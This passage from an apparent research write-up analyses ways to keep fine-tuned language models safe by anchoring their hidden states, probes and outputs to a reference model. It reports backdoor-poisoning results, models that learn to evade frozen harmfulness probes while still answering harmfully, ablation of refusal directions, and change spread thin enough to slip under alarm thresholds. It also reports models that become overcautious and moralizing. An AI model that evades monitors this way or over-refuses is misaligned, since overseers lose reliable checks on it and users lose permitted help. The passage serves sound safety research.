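| Extreme-sports advice | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers each, but the gaps for finance and sports are large. Penalties on layers around 20 would probably detect this route, though training might then find another. Lee and colleagues also started from a location that mattered in an unconstrained model, and training moved elsewhere once they blocked it.

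A smaller experiment also points to the upper half. Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B with ACT twice, once updating all the layers and once updating only the upper half. The fully updated model avoided sycophancy 64% of the time. The other did so 60% of the time but did slightly better on general knowledge. Updating the upper half alone could therefore produce most of the improvement, though the lower layers contributed something.

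In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire tracked which layers changed how they represent a concept when training acted on a single layer. They trained two chat models, based on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, to give fewer harmful answers, using a measure of harmfulness at layer 19. At several points during training, they recomputed each layer's harmfulness direction, which is the difference between the average hidden states for harmful and safe answers. When the training signal passed through a probe, the direction at layer 19 rotated by up to 62 degrees in Mistral and 58 degrees in Llama. Most of the rotation was near and above that layer, with little below about layer 12.

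This fits the idea that a constraint at one layer leaves the layers above it free to drift, but it is weak evidence about matching. Each setting was run only once, and the training was meant to change harmfulness, not to preserve it. A rotated direction also may not mean that the model processes harmfulness differently. With another method, Fel and colleagues rotated the direction by about 50 degrees, and the original probe stayed nearly as accurate as before. In the runs that trained through a probe, the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 upward, so the damage began at lower layers than the angles suggest.

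### Guarding the top of the model

The simplest remedy is to include the final hidden state among the matched layers and freeze the last normalization step and the output matrix, which come after it. The freezing usually takes no extra work, because LoRA adapters on the attention and MLP matrices already leave the output matrix frozen. LDIFS on every fifth layer may not include the last one, but adding it takes only one more term in the sum.

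At the last layer, though, matching hidden states is nearly the same as matching outputs. The vocabulary is usually much larger than the hidden state, so nearly any change in the final state changes some token's score. Matching the final states exactly therefore rules out almost the same changes as matching the output probabilities exactly. When the match is only approximate, KL divergence on the outputs is the better measure, because it weights a change by its effect on the output. Hidden-state matching can add to output matching only at earlier layers.

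That suggests using both penalties on the same anchor inputs. The KL term covers the whole model, including any trainable layers at the top, and its gradient reaches every trainable weight. The two terms can share the same forward passes, so the extra computation is small. The main drawback is that the KL term interferes with new tasks, though separate anchor inputs should reduce this.

There is little evidence that combining a hidden-state penalty with an output penalty works better than an output penalty alone. The closest experiment combined ACT with BCT, its output-side counterpart, on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Jailbreaks succeeded 38.1% of the time after ACT, 5.7% after BCT and 6.6% after both, and the combined model was about as helpful as the one trained with BCT. Irpan and colleagues suspect that the weight on the ACT term was so small that BCT dominated. A better-balanced mixture might therefore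 still help.

Another option is to stop the matching at a middle layer and freeze all the layers above it. This meets the conditions of the guarantee, but both measures are needed. When Lee and colleagues froze all but the lowest four layers and did no matching, refusals fell to 32% or less on all six models, because the changed states from the lower layers altered the output of the frozen ones.

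How much freezing layers limits a model's ability to adapt depends on the task. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) describes earlier methods that freeze safety-critical parameters as effective at keeping a model's baseline safety, but as limiting how well it can adapt. In *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026), leaving the top layers untrained did not hurt performance on Arabic medical questions. Adapters on layers 1 to 34 did best overall, while adapters only in the upper layers did worse, sometimes worse than no training at all.

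A developer might instead freeze a few layers that seem especially important. In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) used CKA to look for layers whose hidden states differ most from those of neighboring layers. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the sharpest changes came between layers 8 and 14. They fine-tuned the model on data containing a backdoor, a hidden phrase that makes the model comply with harmful requests. The backdoor worked 35.0% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, 17.7% when the five layers with the smallest changes were frozen, and 9.0% when the five layers with the sharpest changes were frozen.

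So the choice of layers mattered, but freezing any five gave much of the protection. On Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft, freezing the chosen layers reduced the success rate only from 74.3% to 42.7%. The same layers were also the most useful for learning. When Liu and colleagues trained only those five on ordinary tasks, the loss fell faster and further than when they trained the other five. Freezing them therefore makes the model less able to learn the new task.

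### Restricting the weight updates

Limiting how the weights can change avoids having to choose which layers to match, since the limit can cover every trainable matrix. But penalizing all weight changes equally is crude, and *AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to penalize only those that threaten safety.

Their method starts from two published versions of a model, the base version and the aligned chat version. The difference between their weights, d, serves as the alignment direction. AsFT splits each weight update ΔW into a part along d and a part at right angles to it, and penalizes the second part:

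L = L_task + λ · ‖(I − C)ΔW‖², with C = d(dᵀd)⁻¹dᵀ

The matrix C projects an update onto the alignment direction, and I is the identity matrix. The penalty discourages the part of the update that remains after subtracting this projection. Its effect depends on how the code represents d, so that is worth checking in any implementation. If d is a single long vector, the penalty leaves exactly one direction unpenalized, but if d is an invertible square weight matrix, the formula makes C equal to the identity and the penalty is always zero.

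Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 examples of news classification, of which up to 20% were harmful. Averaged over the different shares of harmful data, the model gave unsafe answers to 4.08% of malicious instructions with AsFT and 21.52% with ordinary fine-tuning. With 20% harmful data, the figures were 6.0% and 46.8%. Accuracy on the news task was about 83% with both methods. Any λ between 0.1 and 10 worked reasonably well, and accuracy dropped above 10.

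It is less clear that the alignment direction explains the result. When Yang and colleagues penalized movement along d instead of across it, the model still gave harmful answers frequently. But if d is a single direction in a space with millions of dimensions, that version restricts almost no updates, while AsFT restricts almost all of them. An ordinary weight penalty might work as well as AsFT. A fair comparison would leave a random direction free instead of d and keep the penalty strength the same.

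Lee and colleagues tested a related method that projects the update onto an alignment direction after training. In Llama-3.1-8B, it restored more refusals than shrinking the update by the same amount, but only when the attackers hadn't prepared for a repair.

AsFT also requires both sets of weights, which developers of closed models have but their customers usually don't. A variant that estimates harmful directions from harmful data needs only the chat model. In one set of runs, it reduced unsafe answers from 14.80% to 9.04%, a smaller reduction than the main version achieved.

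### Penalizing what later layers read

Matching holds the hidden states in place but doesn't control how the upper part uses them. Fel and colleagues propose a penalty that acts on the use itself. It divides the model at one layer into an encoder, which produces the hidden state z, and a readout s(z), such as the score for one class. A unit vector v gives the direction in which z changes when some concept changes. In its gradient form, the penalty is:

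L = L_task + λ · E[(∇s(z) · v)²]

Here ∇s(z) is the gradient of the score with respect to the hidden state, and its product with v measures how much the score changes when the state moves slightly along the concept's direction. E is the average over examples. The penalty is zero when a small change in the concept has no effect on the score, even if the hidden state still contains the concept.

In the two-layer model, the gradient of the score is w. If the concept lies along the first coordinate, then v = (1, 0) and the penalty is λ times the square of the first readout weight. This penalty therefore acts directly on weights that a matching penalty does not constrain.

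Fel and colleagues tested the idea on Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which a model has to tell land birds from water birds. They used 2,066 training pictures in which every land bird appeared on land and every water bird on water, so the background predicted the label as well as the bird did. They estimated the background direction from 64 other birds, each shown on both backgrounds. Then they trained DINOv2, an image model from Meta, without freezing any layers.

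The measure was worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. Ordinary training reached 51.6%. Different versions of the penalty reached 93% to 97.7% when applied at the last layer, and 85.9% to 93.8% when applied at the ninth block, an intermediate layer. A penalty on what the upper part reads can therefore have a large effect even when the task data works against it, though the last layer again seems to be the better place for it.

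The penalty needs examples that isolate the concept, and training has to differentiate through a gradient, which takes extra computation. The developer also has to keep recomputing v, because the concept can move to a new direction. Some versions made the model harder to monitor. With the plain gradient form, a probe at the last layer detected the background almost perfectly, but with the most accurate versions the same probe's accuracy fell nearly to chance.

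The method also works on language models. Training OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with DPO normally makes it more sycophantic. A variant of the method that multiplies the gradient by the strength of the concept in the hidden state kept sycophancy at its earlier level while preserving the gains on general benchmarks. Most of the weight changes were in the few layers just below the penalized one. This is possible because the variant's penalty can reach zero either when the readout ignores the concept or when the hidden state no longer contains it. A matching penalty at the same layer would discourage removing the concept from the hidden state.

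Fel and colleagues' penalty pushes the readout's dependence on a concept toward zero. That makes sense for a misleading background, but a model that refuses dangerous requests has to keep responding to harmfulness. To serve as an anchor, the penalty should instead apply to the difference between the trained model's dependence on the concept and the reference model's. In the two-layer example, the first readout weight went from 1 to −0.2, so this version would be 1.44λ, while the matching penalty stayed at zero. Fel and colleagues didn't test this version, and it would protect only the concepts that the developer thought to list.

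## Choosing the distance measure and the directions

Plain squared distance is a reasonable default for an anchor, because any movement of a hidden state away from the reference adds to the penalty. But it weights every direction equally, so a small move in the right direction can change the output a lot while adding little to the penalty. Weighting directions by their effect on the output reduces that problem. Similarity scores such as CKA make poor anchors, and a penalty on a few chosen directions should only supplement one that covers all directions.

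Most of these options are penalties of the form λ · Δhᵀ M Δh. Here Δh is the trained model's hidden state minus the reference model's, and the matrix M sets how much a shift in each direction counts.

| Measure | Matrix M | Changes that add little or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | I | Short shifts that later layers read strongly |
| Output-sensitive distance | JᵀFJ | Shifts with no effect on the outputs for the anchor inputs |
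| Penalty on one direction v | vvᵀ | Any shift at right angles to v |
| CKA | None | Rotating, rescaling or displacing all the states together |

CKA has no such matrix because it compares the overall arrangement of a set of states, not each state with its counterpart.

### Short shifts with large effects

Suppose a hidden state has length 100 and training shifts it by 2. The squared length of the shift is 4, or 0.04% of the state's squared length of 10,000, and the state turns by only about one degree. But if later layers read that direction with a weight of 5, as in the earlier two-number example, the log-odds of an answer change by 10, which is enough to lower the probability of declining a request from 99.3% to 0.7%.

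Gradient descent favors hidden-state shifts in the direction that lowers the task loss fastest. Near the reference, a shift Δh changes the task loss by about gᵀΔh, where g is the gradient of the task loss with respect to the hidden state. Adding the penalty λ‖Δh‖² and minimizing the sum gives Δh = −g/(2λ), which points in that direction. A larger λ makes the shift smaller without changing its direction.

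Experiments on image models also suggest that the smallest squared distance doesn't always give the best output. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) joined the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another that had the same design but a different random start. A single linear layer between them translated the first network's hidden states into the second's. They fitted this layer in two ways, once by minimizing the squared distance to the second network's own states and once by training it to make the combined network reproduce the second network's outputs. The upper layers stayed frozen both times.

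On ResNet-20, a small image classifier, training on the outputs gave nearly perfect accuracy. Minimizing squared distance worked fairly well at some depths, but accuracy collapsed at others. In a ten-layer network, training on the outputs started from the smallest squared distance, so the distance could only grow, yet the outputs improved. These gaps were probably larger than they would be with an anchor, because the two networks had never been copies of each other.

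### Weighting shifts by their effect on the output

A better measure would count each shift by how much it changes the next-token probabilities. Suppose the layers above the matched one are frozen. The scores they give the tokens, before softmax, are called logits. If the reference probabilities are pᵢ and a shift changes the logits by Δzᵢ, the KL divergence between the old and new probabilities is:

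KL = log Σᵢ pᵢ exp(Δzᵢ) − Σᵢ pᵢ Δzᵢ

For small logit changes Δzᵢ, the KL divergence between the original and changed output distributions is approximately half the variance of Δzᵢ, with each token weighted by its original probability pᵢ. Raising every logit by the same amount gives zero variance, which is correct because softmax then returns the same probabilities. In matrix form the variance is Δzᵀ F Δz, where F = diag(p) − ppᵀ is the Fisher matrix of the output distribution.

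A small shift Δh changes the logits by about J Δh, where J contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the hidden state. Substituting this into the variance gives the output-sensitive distance:

KL ≈ ½ Δhᵀ Jᵀ F J Δh

J measures how strongly each direction affects the logits through the frozen layers, and F measures how much the resulting change in logits affects the output distribution at the current probabilities. Because attention lets earlier tokens influence later ones, Δh should include the shifts at every position the output depends on. The developer then sums the result over every next-token prediction in the text.

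In the two-number example, the log-odds were four times the first number plus three times the second. The shifts (0.3, −0.4) and (0.4, 0.3) have the same squared length, 0.25. The output-sensitive distance, which approximates the KL divergence, is zero for the first shift and 0.61 for the second. The exact KL divergence for the second is 0.39, so the approximation is rough for a shift that large. When the second shift is a tenth of the size, the approximation is 0.0061 and the exact value is 0.0059.

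The approximation can fail badly when the model is confident. Suppose the model declines a request with 99.9% probability, and a shift reduces that to 0.1%. The exact KL divergence is about 7, but the formula gives only about 0.10, because F is tiny when one answer has nearly all the probability. Safety-trained models are often that confident about refusing, so this measure shouldn't replace the exact output KL penalty.

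On a single text, the formula only approximates what an output KL penalty measures directly. It becomes more useful when the developer averages JᵀFJ over many texts. Because the frozen layers are nonlinear, a shift in the same direction can affect the output differently from one text to the next. The shift (0.3, −0.4) has no effect when the weights are (4, 3), but if the weights on another text are (3, −4), it changes the log-odds by 2.5. An output KL penalty on the first text would not penalize that shift, but a penalty that uses the averaged matrix would.

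A practical version would be M = average(JᵀFJ) + εI, where the small constant ε ensures that every direction is penalized at least slightly. For one token position and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the matrix has about 17 million entries, which is manageable. LDIFS, the representation constraint and ACT all used unweighted distances, so it is unclear how much this weighting would help. The weighting also assumes that the upper layers stay frozen. If they train too, the stored J becomes out of date and the penalty no longer reflects how those layers respond to the hidden state.

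### Very large activations

Raw squared distance also gives too much weight to coordinates with very large values. In many language models, a few coordinates are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest, especially at the first token. Suppose one coordinate has a value of 1,000 and 4,000 others have values around 1. A 1% drift in the large coordinate adds 100 to the penalty, as much as moving 400 of the others by half their value. A developer who sets λ by looking at the total penalty may therefore hold the large coordinate in place while leaving the others almost unconstrained.

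Scaling each state to length one, as in the image version of LDIFS, doesn't stop a few large coordinates from dominating the distance, because it divides every coordinate of a state by the same number. Dividing each coordinate by how much it usually varies in the reference model would make their contributions comparable, but it can amplify noise in coordinates that hardly vary.

Similarity scores based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA) remove differences in scale, which can exaggerate small random differences. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) compared copies of the language model BERT that differed only in their random initialization. By one CCA-based measure, the seventh layer of one copy was further from the seventh layer of the other than from any other layer in its own network, so small random differences outweighed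 large differences in depth. A developer who rescales coordinates should therefore limit how much the scaling can amplify coordinates that vary little.

Leaving out tokens with unusually large states is simpler, but the choice of tokens must not depend on the model in training. Fel and colleagues trained models against a harmfulness probe and excluded any token whose hidden state was more than twice as long as the base model's median. Training made the hidden states longer, until some tokens passed the limit and the penalty no longer applied to them. The loss could then be low just because those tokens were excluded. Using the frozen reference's states to decide which tokens to skip can avoid this, because training can't change those states.

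The output-sensitive distance handles differences in scale better. If a coordinate is large but the later layers give it a correspondingly small weight, the size and the weight cancel in J Δh. Size is also a poor guide to importance. When Csiszárik and colleagues passed hidden states through a layer that kept only 4, 8 or 16 dimensions, choosing the dimensions by their effect on the output worked better than keeping those with the most variation.

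### Similarity scores and behavior

To compute CKA, a developer puts the reference model's hidden states for a set of texts in the rows of a matrix X, puts the trained model's in Y, and subtracts the average of each column. In its usual linear form, the score is:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A score of 1 means the texts are arranged the same way relative to one another in both models. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists the changes that leave the score at 1, which include rotating or rescaling all the states and adding the same vector to each.

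Frozen upper layers can produce very different outputs after such changes. In the two-layer model from the previous section, the hidden state (3, 1) and the readout weights (1, −1) gave a score of 2, so the model declined the request. Rotating every state by 180 degrees turns (3, 1) into (−3, −1) and the score into −2, so the model now complies with this request and declines every request it used to comply with. CKA is still 1, but the squared distance for this one state is 40.

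Ignoring a vector that training adds to every hidden state is just as risky, because adding one fixed vector can be enough to misalign a model.

Csiszárik and colleagues conclude that CKA is unsuitable as a direct matching objective because it ignores rotations. They also cite work on continual learning by Mirzadeh and others in which CKA stayed constant while accuracy on earlier tasks dropped drastically, the kind of failure an anchor is supposed to prevent.

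CKA also gives little weight to directions in which the states vary less, even if those directions carry useful information. Ding and colleagues deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer one by one, starting with those that varied least. They counted the change as detectable once it exceeded the difference between two copies of BERT trained from different random starts. At that point, they tested how well a linear classifier could tell positive from negative film reviews using the remaining components. Its accuracy before any deletions was 80%, and chance was 50%.

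| Measure | Share of components deleted before the change was detectable | Classifier accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Squared distance after the best rotation | About 85% | 70% |
| Weighted CCA | About 55% | 75% |

CKA did poorly because its formula weights each component by the square of its variance. If one component has a variance of 100 and 99 others have a variance of 1 each, deleting all 99 removes about half the total variance but lowers CKA only to 0.995. The exact thresholds don't apply to anchoring, where the trained model starts as a copy of the reference and much smaller changes should be detectable. The ranking of the measures is more informative, and it suggests that squared distance detects losses that CKA does not.

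A low CKA score doesn't show that behavior has changed, either. Csiszárik and colleagues inserted a linear layer into a trained image classifier and trained it to lower CKA while keeping the classifier's answers the same. CKA fell below 0.7, but accuracy hardly changed. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that merely duplicating features can push CKA toward zero.

A small batch makes the score even less reliable. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that the standard estimate approaches 1, even for unrelated random data, as the number of features grows relative to the number of samples. If a developer compares 32 texts using one 4,096-number hidden state per text, a high score is very little evidence that the hidden states match. A corrected estimate removes this bias, but it still doesn't change when the hidden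 states are rotated.

Another way to compare networks is to test whether one can use the other's hidden states, as Csiszárik and colleagues did. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) applied this test to inputs generated so that one of the networks would represent them the way it represents ordinary test images. On these inputs, CKA could differ significantly from how well the networks worked together.

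Similar hidden states guarantee similar function under some conditions. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, prove that if each of two representations contains all the information the other has about the input, they support any task determined by that input equally well. But solving a task equally well doesn't guarantee that two networks have similar hidden states, because they can keep different information that the task doesn't need.

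They then compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image models, counting two layers as functionally similar when the combined network kept more than 95% of the original's accuracy. As the share of variation that one layer's states could explain in the other's approached 100%, so did the chance that the two were functionally similar. Many pairs with low similarity between their hidden states were also functionally similar.

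The result has an important limitation for anchoring, because Almudévar and Ortega fitted a new translation layer for each pair before testing how well it worked. A representation rotated by 180 degrees would pass, because the translation layer could rotate it back. A deployed model has no such layer, so the hidden states have to work as they are. If the translation layer must leave the hidden states unchanged, the paper's similarity score becomes one minus the ratio of squared distance to variance. A perfect score then means the hidden states match exactly, so frozen upper layers would give the same outputs.

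### Constraining only chosen directions

Developers often want to preserve a particular property, such as how strongly the hidden state represents harmfulness. If direction v represents that property, the penalty λ(vᵀΔh)² keeps the hidden state's component along v close to the reference's. In a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, this constrains one dimension and leaves 4,095 free, so the model can learn other things with little interference. However, training can also move the property into the free dimensions.

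In experiments on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with misleading backgrounds, Fel and colleagues penalized the classifier's dependence on the background direction while all of the image model's layers continued to train. When they kept the direction fixed at its starting value, the classifier stopped using it, but the image model began representing the background along a different direction. When they recomputed the direction every 50 training steps, accuracy on the worst group rose from about 85% to 95%.

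An analysis of a two-layer linear model explains how training can rebuild a concept that has been removed from the hidden state. Suppose a fixed operation removes the concept's direction before the hidden state reaches the readout. If the concept helped with the task, removing it leaves errors that correlate with it. The gradient then begins to rebuild the concept at a rate proportional to that correlation, along a direction that the readout already uses for other features. In a simulation, the correlation between the concept and one coordinate available to the readout rose from 0.02 to 0.61.

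If a concept left one direction in the hidden states and reappeared at the same strength along another at right angles to it, full hidden-state matching with squared distance would penalize both changes. But the new encoding grows where the readout is already sensitive, so a small shift may be enough to encode the concept. Squared distance ignores this sensitivity, so weighting by JᵀFJ would increase the penalty on such a shift.

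The choice of direction also matters when the model is frozen. Using a frozen image model, Fel and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of about 90% with the difference between the average hidden states for water and land backgrounds, but only about 80% with the direction from a trained probe. A probe can detect a concept accurately without pointing in the direction that the hidden state moves when the concept changes. An anchor that preserves a concept should therefore probably start with the difference in averages.

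Penalizing one direction may not be enough. Fel and colleagues also trained a classifier to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. In the training data, every patient with a collapsed lung had a chest drain and no one else did, so the classifier could rely on the drain. Worst-group accuracy was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% after training on balanced data. Penalizing a set of directions that an AI agent helped identify matched or exceeded the balanced result in several cases, and sets of eight worked better than single directions. The drain could appear in different places and at different angles, which may explain why one direction didn't capture it. The image model was frozen, so the experiment doesn't show whether penalizing eight directions would stop a model that is still being trained from encoding the drain in a new way.

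### Frozen and updated probes

The clearest evidence from language models comes from *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon et al., 2026). Libon and colleagues started with two models that complied with harmful requests, Mistral 7B Instruct, which lacked safety training, and Llama 3 8B Instruct, after they had removed its tendency to refuse. They trained a probe to detect harmfulness from the hidden states at layer 19, using 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers.

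At each training step, the model wrote new answers and the probe scored every token, with positive scores meaning harmful. The loss for a token with score z was max(0, 1 + z), which is zero when z is −1 or lower. A separate KL penalty on ordinary instructions kept the model close to its starting behavior.

With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero but the models kept giving harmful answers. Their scores on StrongREJECT, which rates how harmful answers are from 0 to 1, stayed above 0.40 with every kind of probe, including a set of 16 nonlinear ones. Updating the probes after each training step greatly reduced harmfulness and hardly affected general ability. When Fel and colleagues repeated the method with updated linear probes, the score fell from 0.70 to 0.16 on Mistral and from 0.71 to 0.19 on Llama.

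Libon and colleagues also examined how training had evaded the frozen probe. The hidden states for harmful and harmless answers had moved together until both were on the side that the probe classed as harmless. A new linear probe could still tell the two groups apart about as well as before training. The change was mostly a shift of the whole set of states. Squared distance from a frozen copy would have detected this shift on those texts, but CKA would have missed it.

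The updated probes had to turn by up to 90 degrees to follow the changing hidden states. Training new probes from scratch after every step worked about as well as updating the old ones, so the benefit came from fitting the probes to the current model.

Unlike an anchoring penalty, the probe loss in this experiment has no reference state, so it is zero anywhere on the harmless side of the boundary. A matching penalty is zero only when the states are the same as the reference's. Libon and colleagues were also trying to change a harmful model, whereas anchoring is meant to preserve a safe one. Matching their models to the starting copy on harmful requests would have preserved the harmful answers.

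Training without a reference for good behavior produced some odd responses. When a user asked the Llama model how to make a bomb, it gave a recipe for fajitas, calling them a "bomb dish". Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of answers in the selected models with updated probes, and many of Mistral's answers were broken text. Anchoring to a model that refuses clearly would give training a more specific target.

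The same method improved honesty in Qwen3-14B. On a test of whether the model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, its score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with single linear probes and to 0.75 with sets of them. The number of probes made little difference to harmfulness in Mistral, so how much it helps to cover several directions seems to depend on the property.

### Leaks in concept ablation

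Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) blocks chosen directions instead of penalizing them. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* describes how the method looks for directions related to misalignment, then removes them from the hidden states throughout fine-tuning. This also stops gradients from passing along those directions. After training, the model runs without the removal.

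One way to find the directions is to fine-tune the model once without protection and look for the main differences between its hidden states and the original's. In models trained to write insecure code, CAFT with these directions reduced general misalignment 18-fold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and 6-fold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. Both could still write insecure code.

The researchers caution that the blocked directions may be "leaky", so the model could still learn the unwanted concept without using them. It could also learn a different unwanted behavior that nobody had thought to block. Similarly, when Ustaomeroglu and Qu applied a penalty to 20 features, misalignment returned through other features at the same layer.

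In a discussion below the post, the researchers report testing CAFT's two effects separately. In one model, removing the directions from the hidden states while letting gradients through worked almost as well as the full method. In the other, this didn't reduce misalignment at all, but blocking only the gradients recovered most of the benefit. They suggest that when blocking gradients alone fails, later layers may learn to read more from the same directions, or training may find other misaligned directions. They haven't tested either explanation directly.

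CAFT sets the blocked part of the hidden state to zero, but zero has no special meaning in the residual stream. If the original model's value along a misaligned direction is negative, setting it to zero moves the state toward misalignment. A matching penalty uses the reference model's value for each text, which makes more sense when the goal is to preserve that model's behavior.

### Refitting without losing the fixed point

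A fixed direction can stop tracking a concept as the concept moves, but updating the reference model would let small changes accumulate. In the earlier example with λ = 10, the penalty stopped the hidden state after it had moved 0.05. If the developer then made the current model the new reference, the state could move another 0.05. After 40 such updates, it would have moved the full 2 units that it would have moved without a penalty, but the measured distance would never have exceeded 0.05.

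The developer can avoid this by updating only the direction. Libon and colleagues refitted their probes on the same labeled answers each time and kept the KL penalty tied to the original model. The labels gave the probes a separate fixed reference, because whether an answer is harmful doesn't depend on how the model represents it.

An anchor could work in the same way. The developer would keep the frozen reference for the squared distance and the output KL penalty, and add a probe penalty whose direction is refitted as the model trains. For each labeled text, the probe's target would be the frozen model's reading along its original direction. The probe penalty alone wouldn't guarantee the same behavior, because if the concept moved to a new direction that frozen upper layers didn't use, the refitted probe could still give the right reading while the output changed.

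Another option is to measure the concept in the frozen model. Fel and colleagues ran each newly written answer through a frozen copy of the original model, measured harmfulness along a fixed direction there, and used the result as a reward. Training couldn't change how the frozen copy represented harmfulness. On both Mistral and Llama, the StrongREJECT score fell to 0.01, and the original probe still worked well on the trained model. Freezing the copy wasn't essential for reducing harmfulness on Mistral, where a version that refitted the direction on the trained model reduced it just as much.

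However, the frozen copy receives only the text, so it can't be used to check whether the trained model reached its answer the same way as before. The method also made the models more cautious. They answered 80% and 86% of the safe prompts in a test of excessive refusal, down from 98% before training. After longer training, some answers became moralizing passages or repeated refusals that still received good scores.

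Developers who refit a direction on the trained model also have to decide how often to do so. On Waterbirds, the concept could grow back if refits were too far apart, and the right interval depended on the learning rate and how much the concept helped the task. In a small simulated network, Fel and colleagues removed the concept's direction entirely at each refit. With 20 to 100 steps between refits, removing the rebuilt direction also removed useful features, and accuracy fell to about 50%, although the network could have reached 65% without the concept. Refitting every 10 steps or fewer kept accuracy high, but only because the network had moved the concept into a nonlinear encoding.

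## Allowing for changes spread across many places

Many small shifts in a model's hidden states can change its behavior as much as one large shift, but a squared penalty is usually smaller for the many small ones. Developers should track the combined effect of all the shifts, not just the largest at any one layer or token. They should also match each example's hidden state to the reference, because training can rearrange the states without changing their average.

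### Why squared distance favors spreading

Suppose the output depends on the hidden states at k places, such as k token positions. At each place it depends on the state along one direction, with a readout of length one, so a shift of length a along that direction contributes a to the total effect. Suppose also that the contributions add. Training can then produce a total effect E by shifting every place by E/k, and the summed squared distance is:

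k · (E/k)² = E²/k

An effect of 10 adds 100 to the penalty if it comes from one place, but only 4 if it is spread across 25 places with a shift of 0.4 at each. Averaging the penalty over a fixed set of places doesn't help, because it divides both penalties by the same number.

Spreading a change across many places also weakens a penalty that looked strong when the developer set it. In the earlier example with λ = 10, the penalty stopped a hidden state after it moved 0.05. If 25 places contribute to the same effect, each can move 0.05, for a total of 1.25.

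If the readouts have different strengths wᵢ, the smallest possible penalty is E² divided by the sum of the wᵢ². This minimum is therefore the same for one place with a readout of strength 5 as for 25 places with readouts of strength 1. The same arithmetic applies to directions within a single hidden state. If the output depends with strength 1 on each of 25 directions at right angles to one another, they amount to one combined direction with a readout of strength 5. The output-sensitive distance from the previous section would give that combined direction more weight.

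This result is derived, not measured, and real networks only partly satisfy its assumptions. The assumptions fit the tokens of an answer fairly well, because the log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. They don't fit a single attention head, because its weights on earlier tokens sum to one. If a head attends equally to 25 tokens, moving its output by 10 takes a shift of 10 at every token, which adds 2,500 to the penalty.

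Spreading a change across layers can also increase the penalty, because shifts accumulate in the residual stream. If 25 matched layers each add 0.4 in the same direction, the hidden states end up 0.4 from the reference after the first layer, 0.8 after the second, and 10 after the last, and the squared distances sum to 884. Making the whole change at the last layer gives a penalty of 100. Spreading the change lowers the penalty only if the network uses each shift and then cancels it before the shifts accumulate.

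### Setting alarm thresholds

Suppose a developer sets an alarm for any token whose squared distance from the reference exceeds 1. A single shift of 10 triggers it, but 25 shifts of 0.4 don't, because each has a squared distance of only 0.16. A threshold of 0.1 would catch them, but the alarm might also go off constantly during harmless training.

Adding up the squared distances helps, but the total doesn't distinguish a coordinated change from random drift. Twenty-five shifts of 0.4 give a total of 4 whether they reinforce one another or cancel out. Adding up the signed shifts along the directions that affect the output is more informative, because the sum is typically about 2 if the signs are random and 10 if all the shifts push the same way. Measuring the KL divergence of the outputs also captures the combined effect, and the developer doesn't need to know the directions to do it.

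Some background drift in hidden states is normal. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, continued training language models and found that fixed probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps, even though the models still contained the information the probes had detected. Fitting a linear map with an offset between the old and new hidden states restored the probes in all nine cases. A rotation recovered only about half of the lost performance, and full recovery required a further change spanning roughly 16 to 64 directions. A developer may therefore have to find a harmful change within drift that already covers many directions. These models had no matching penalty, so the result doesn't show that penalties cause spreading.

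### Whether refusal occupies one direction

A penalty on a few directions is safest if the behavior depends only on those directions. Most of the evidence on this concerns refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) took the difference between chat models' average hidden states on harmful and harmless instructions. Removing this direction at every layer and token made the models much less likely to refuse harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The paper concluded that the direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal.

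In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) later used gradient descent to find other directions with the same effect in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. In every model, they found sets of up to five directions, all at right angles to each other, whose positive combinations also controlled refusal. The larger Qwen models seemed to support larger sets.

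Directions at right angles can still belong to one mechanism. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one refusal direction, another at right angles to it also weakened in later layers. They therefore searched for directions that barely affected each other in this way, and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together made the model comply more often, and removing four increased compliance more than removing the original single direction. The gains shrank beyond four directions, so the contributions don't add as neatly as the derivation assumes.

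Refusal also varies with the reason for refusing. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, professional advice, incomplete questions and requests beyond a model's abilities. The directions for different categories typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A penalty on one direction would therefore count only 16% to 36% of the squared length of a shift along another.

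Joad and colleagues then removed each direction in turn and counted how many previously refused prompts the model stopped refusing. They also tried removing a single direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories. The table gives the percentage of refusals that each removal eliminated.

| Model | Best direction from one category | Mixed direction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 73.5 | 87.1 |
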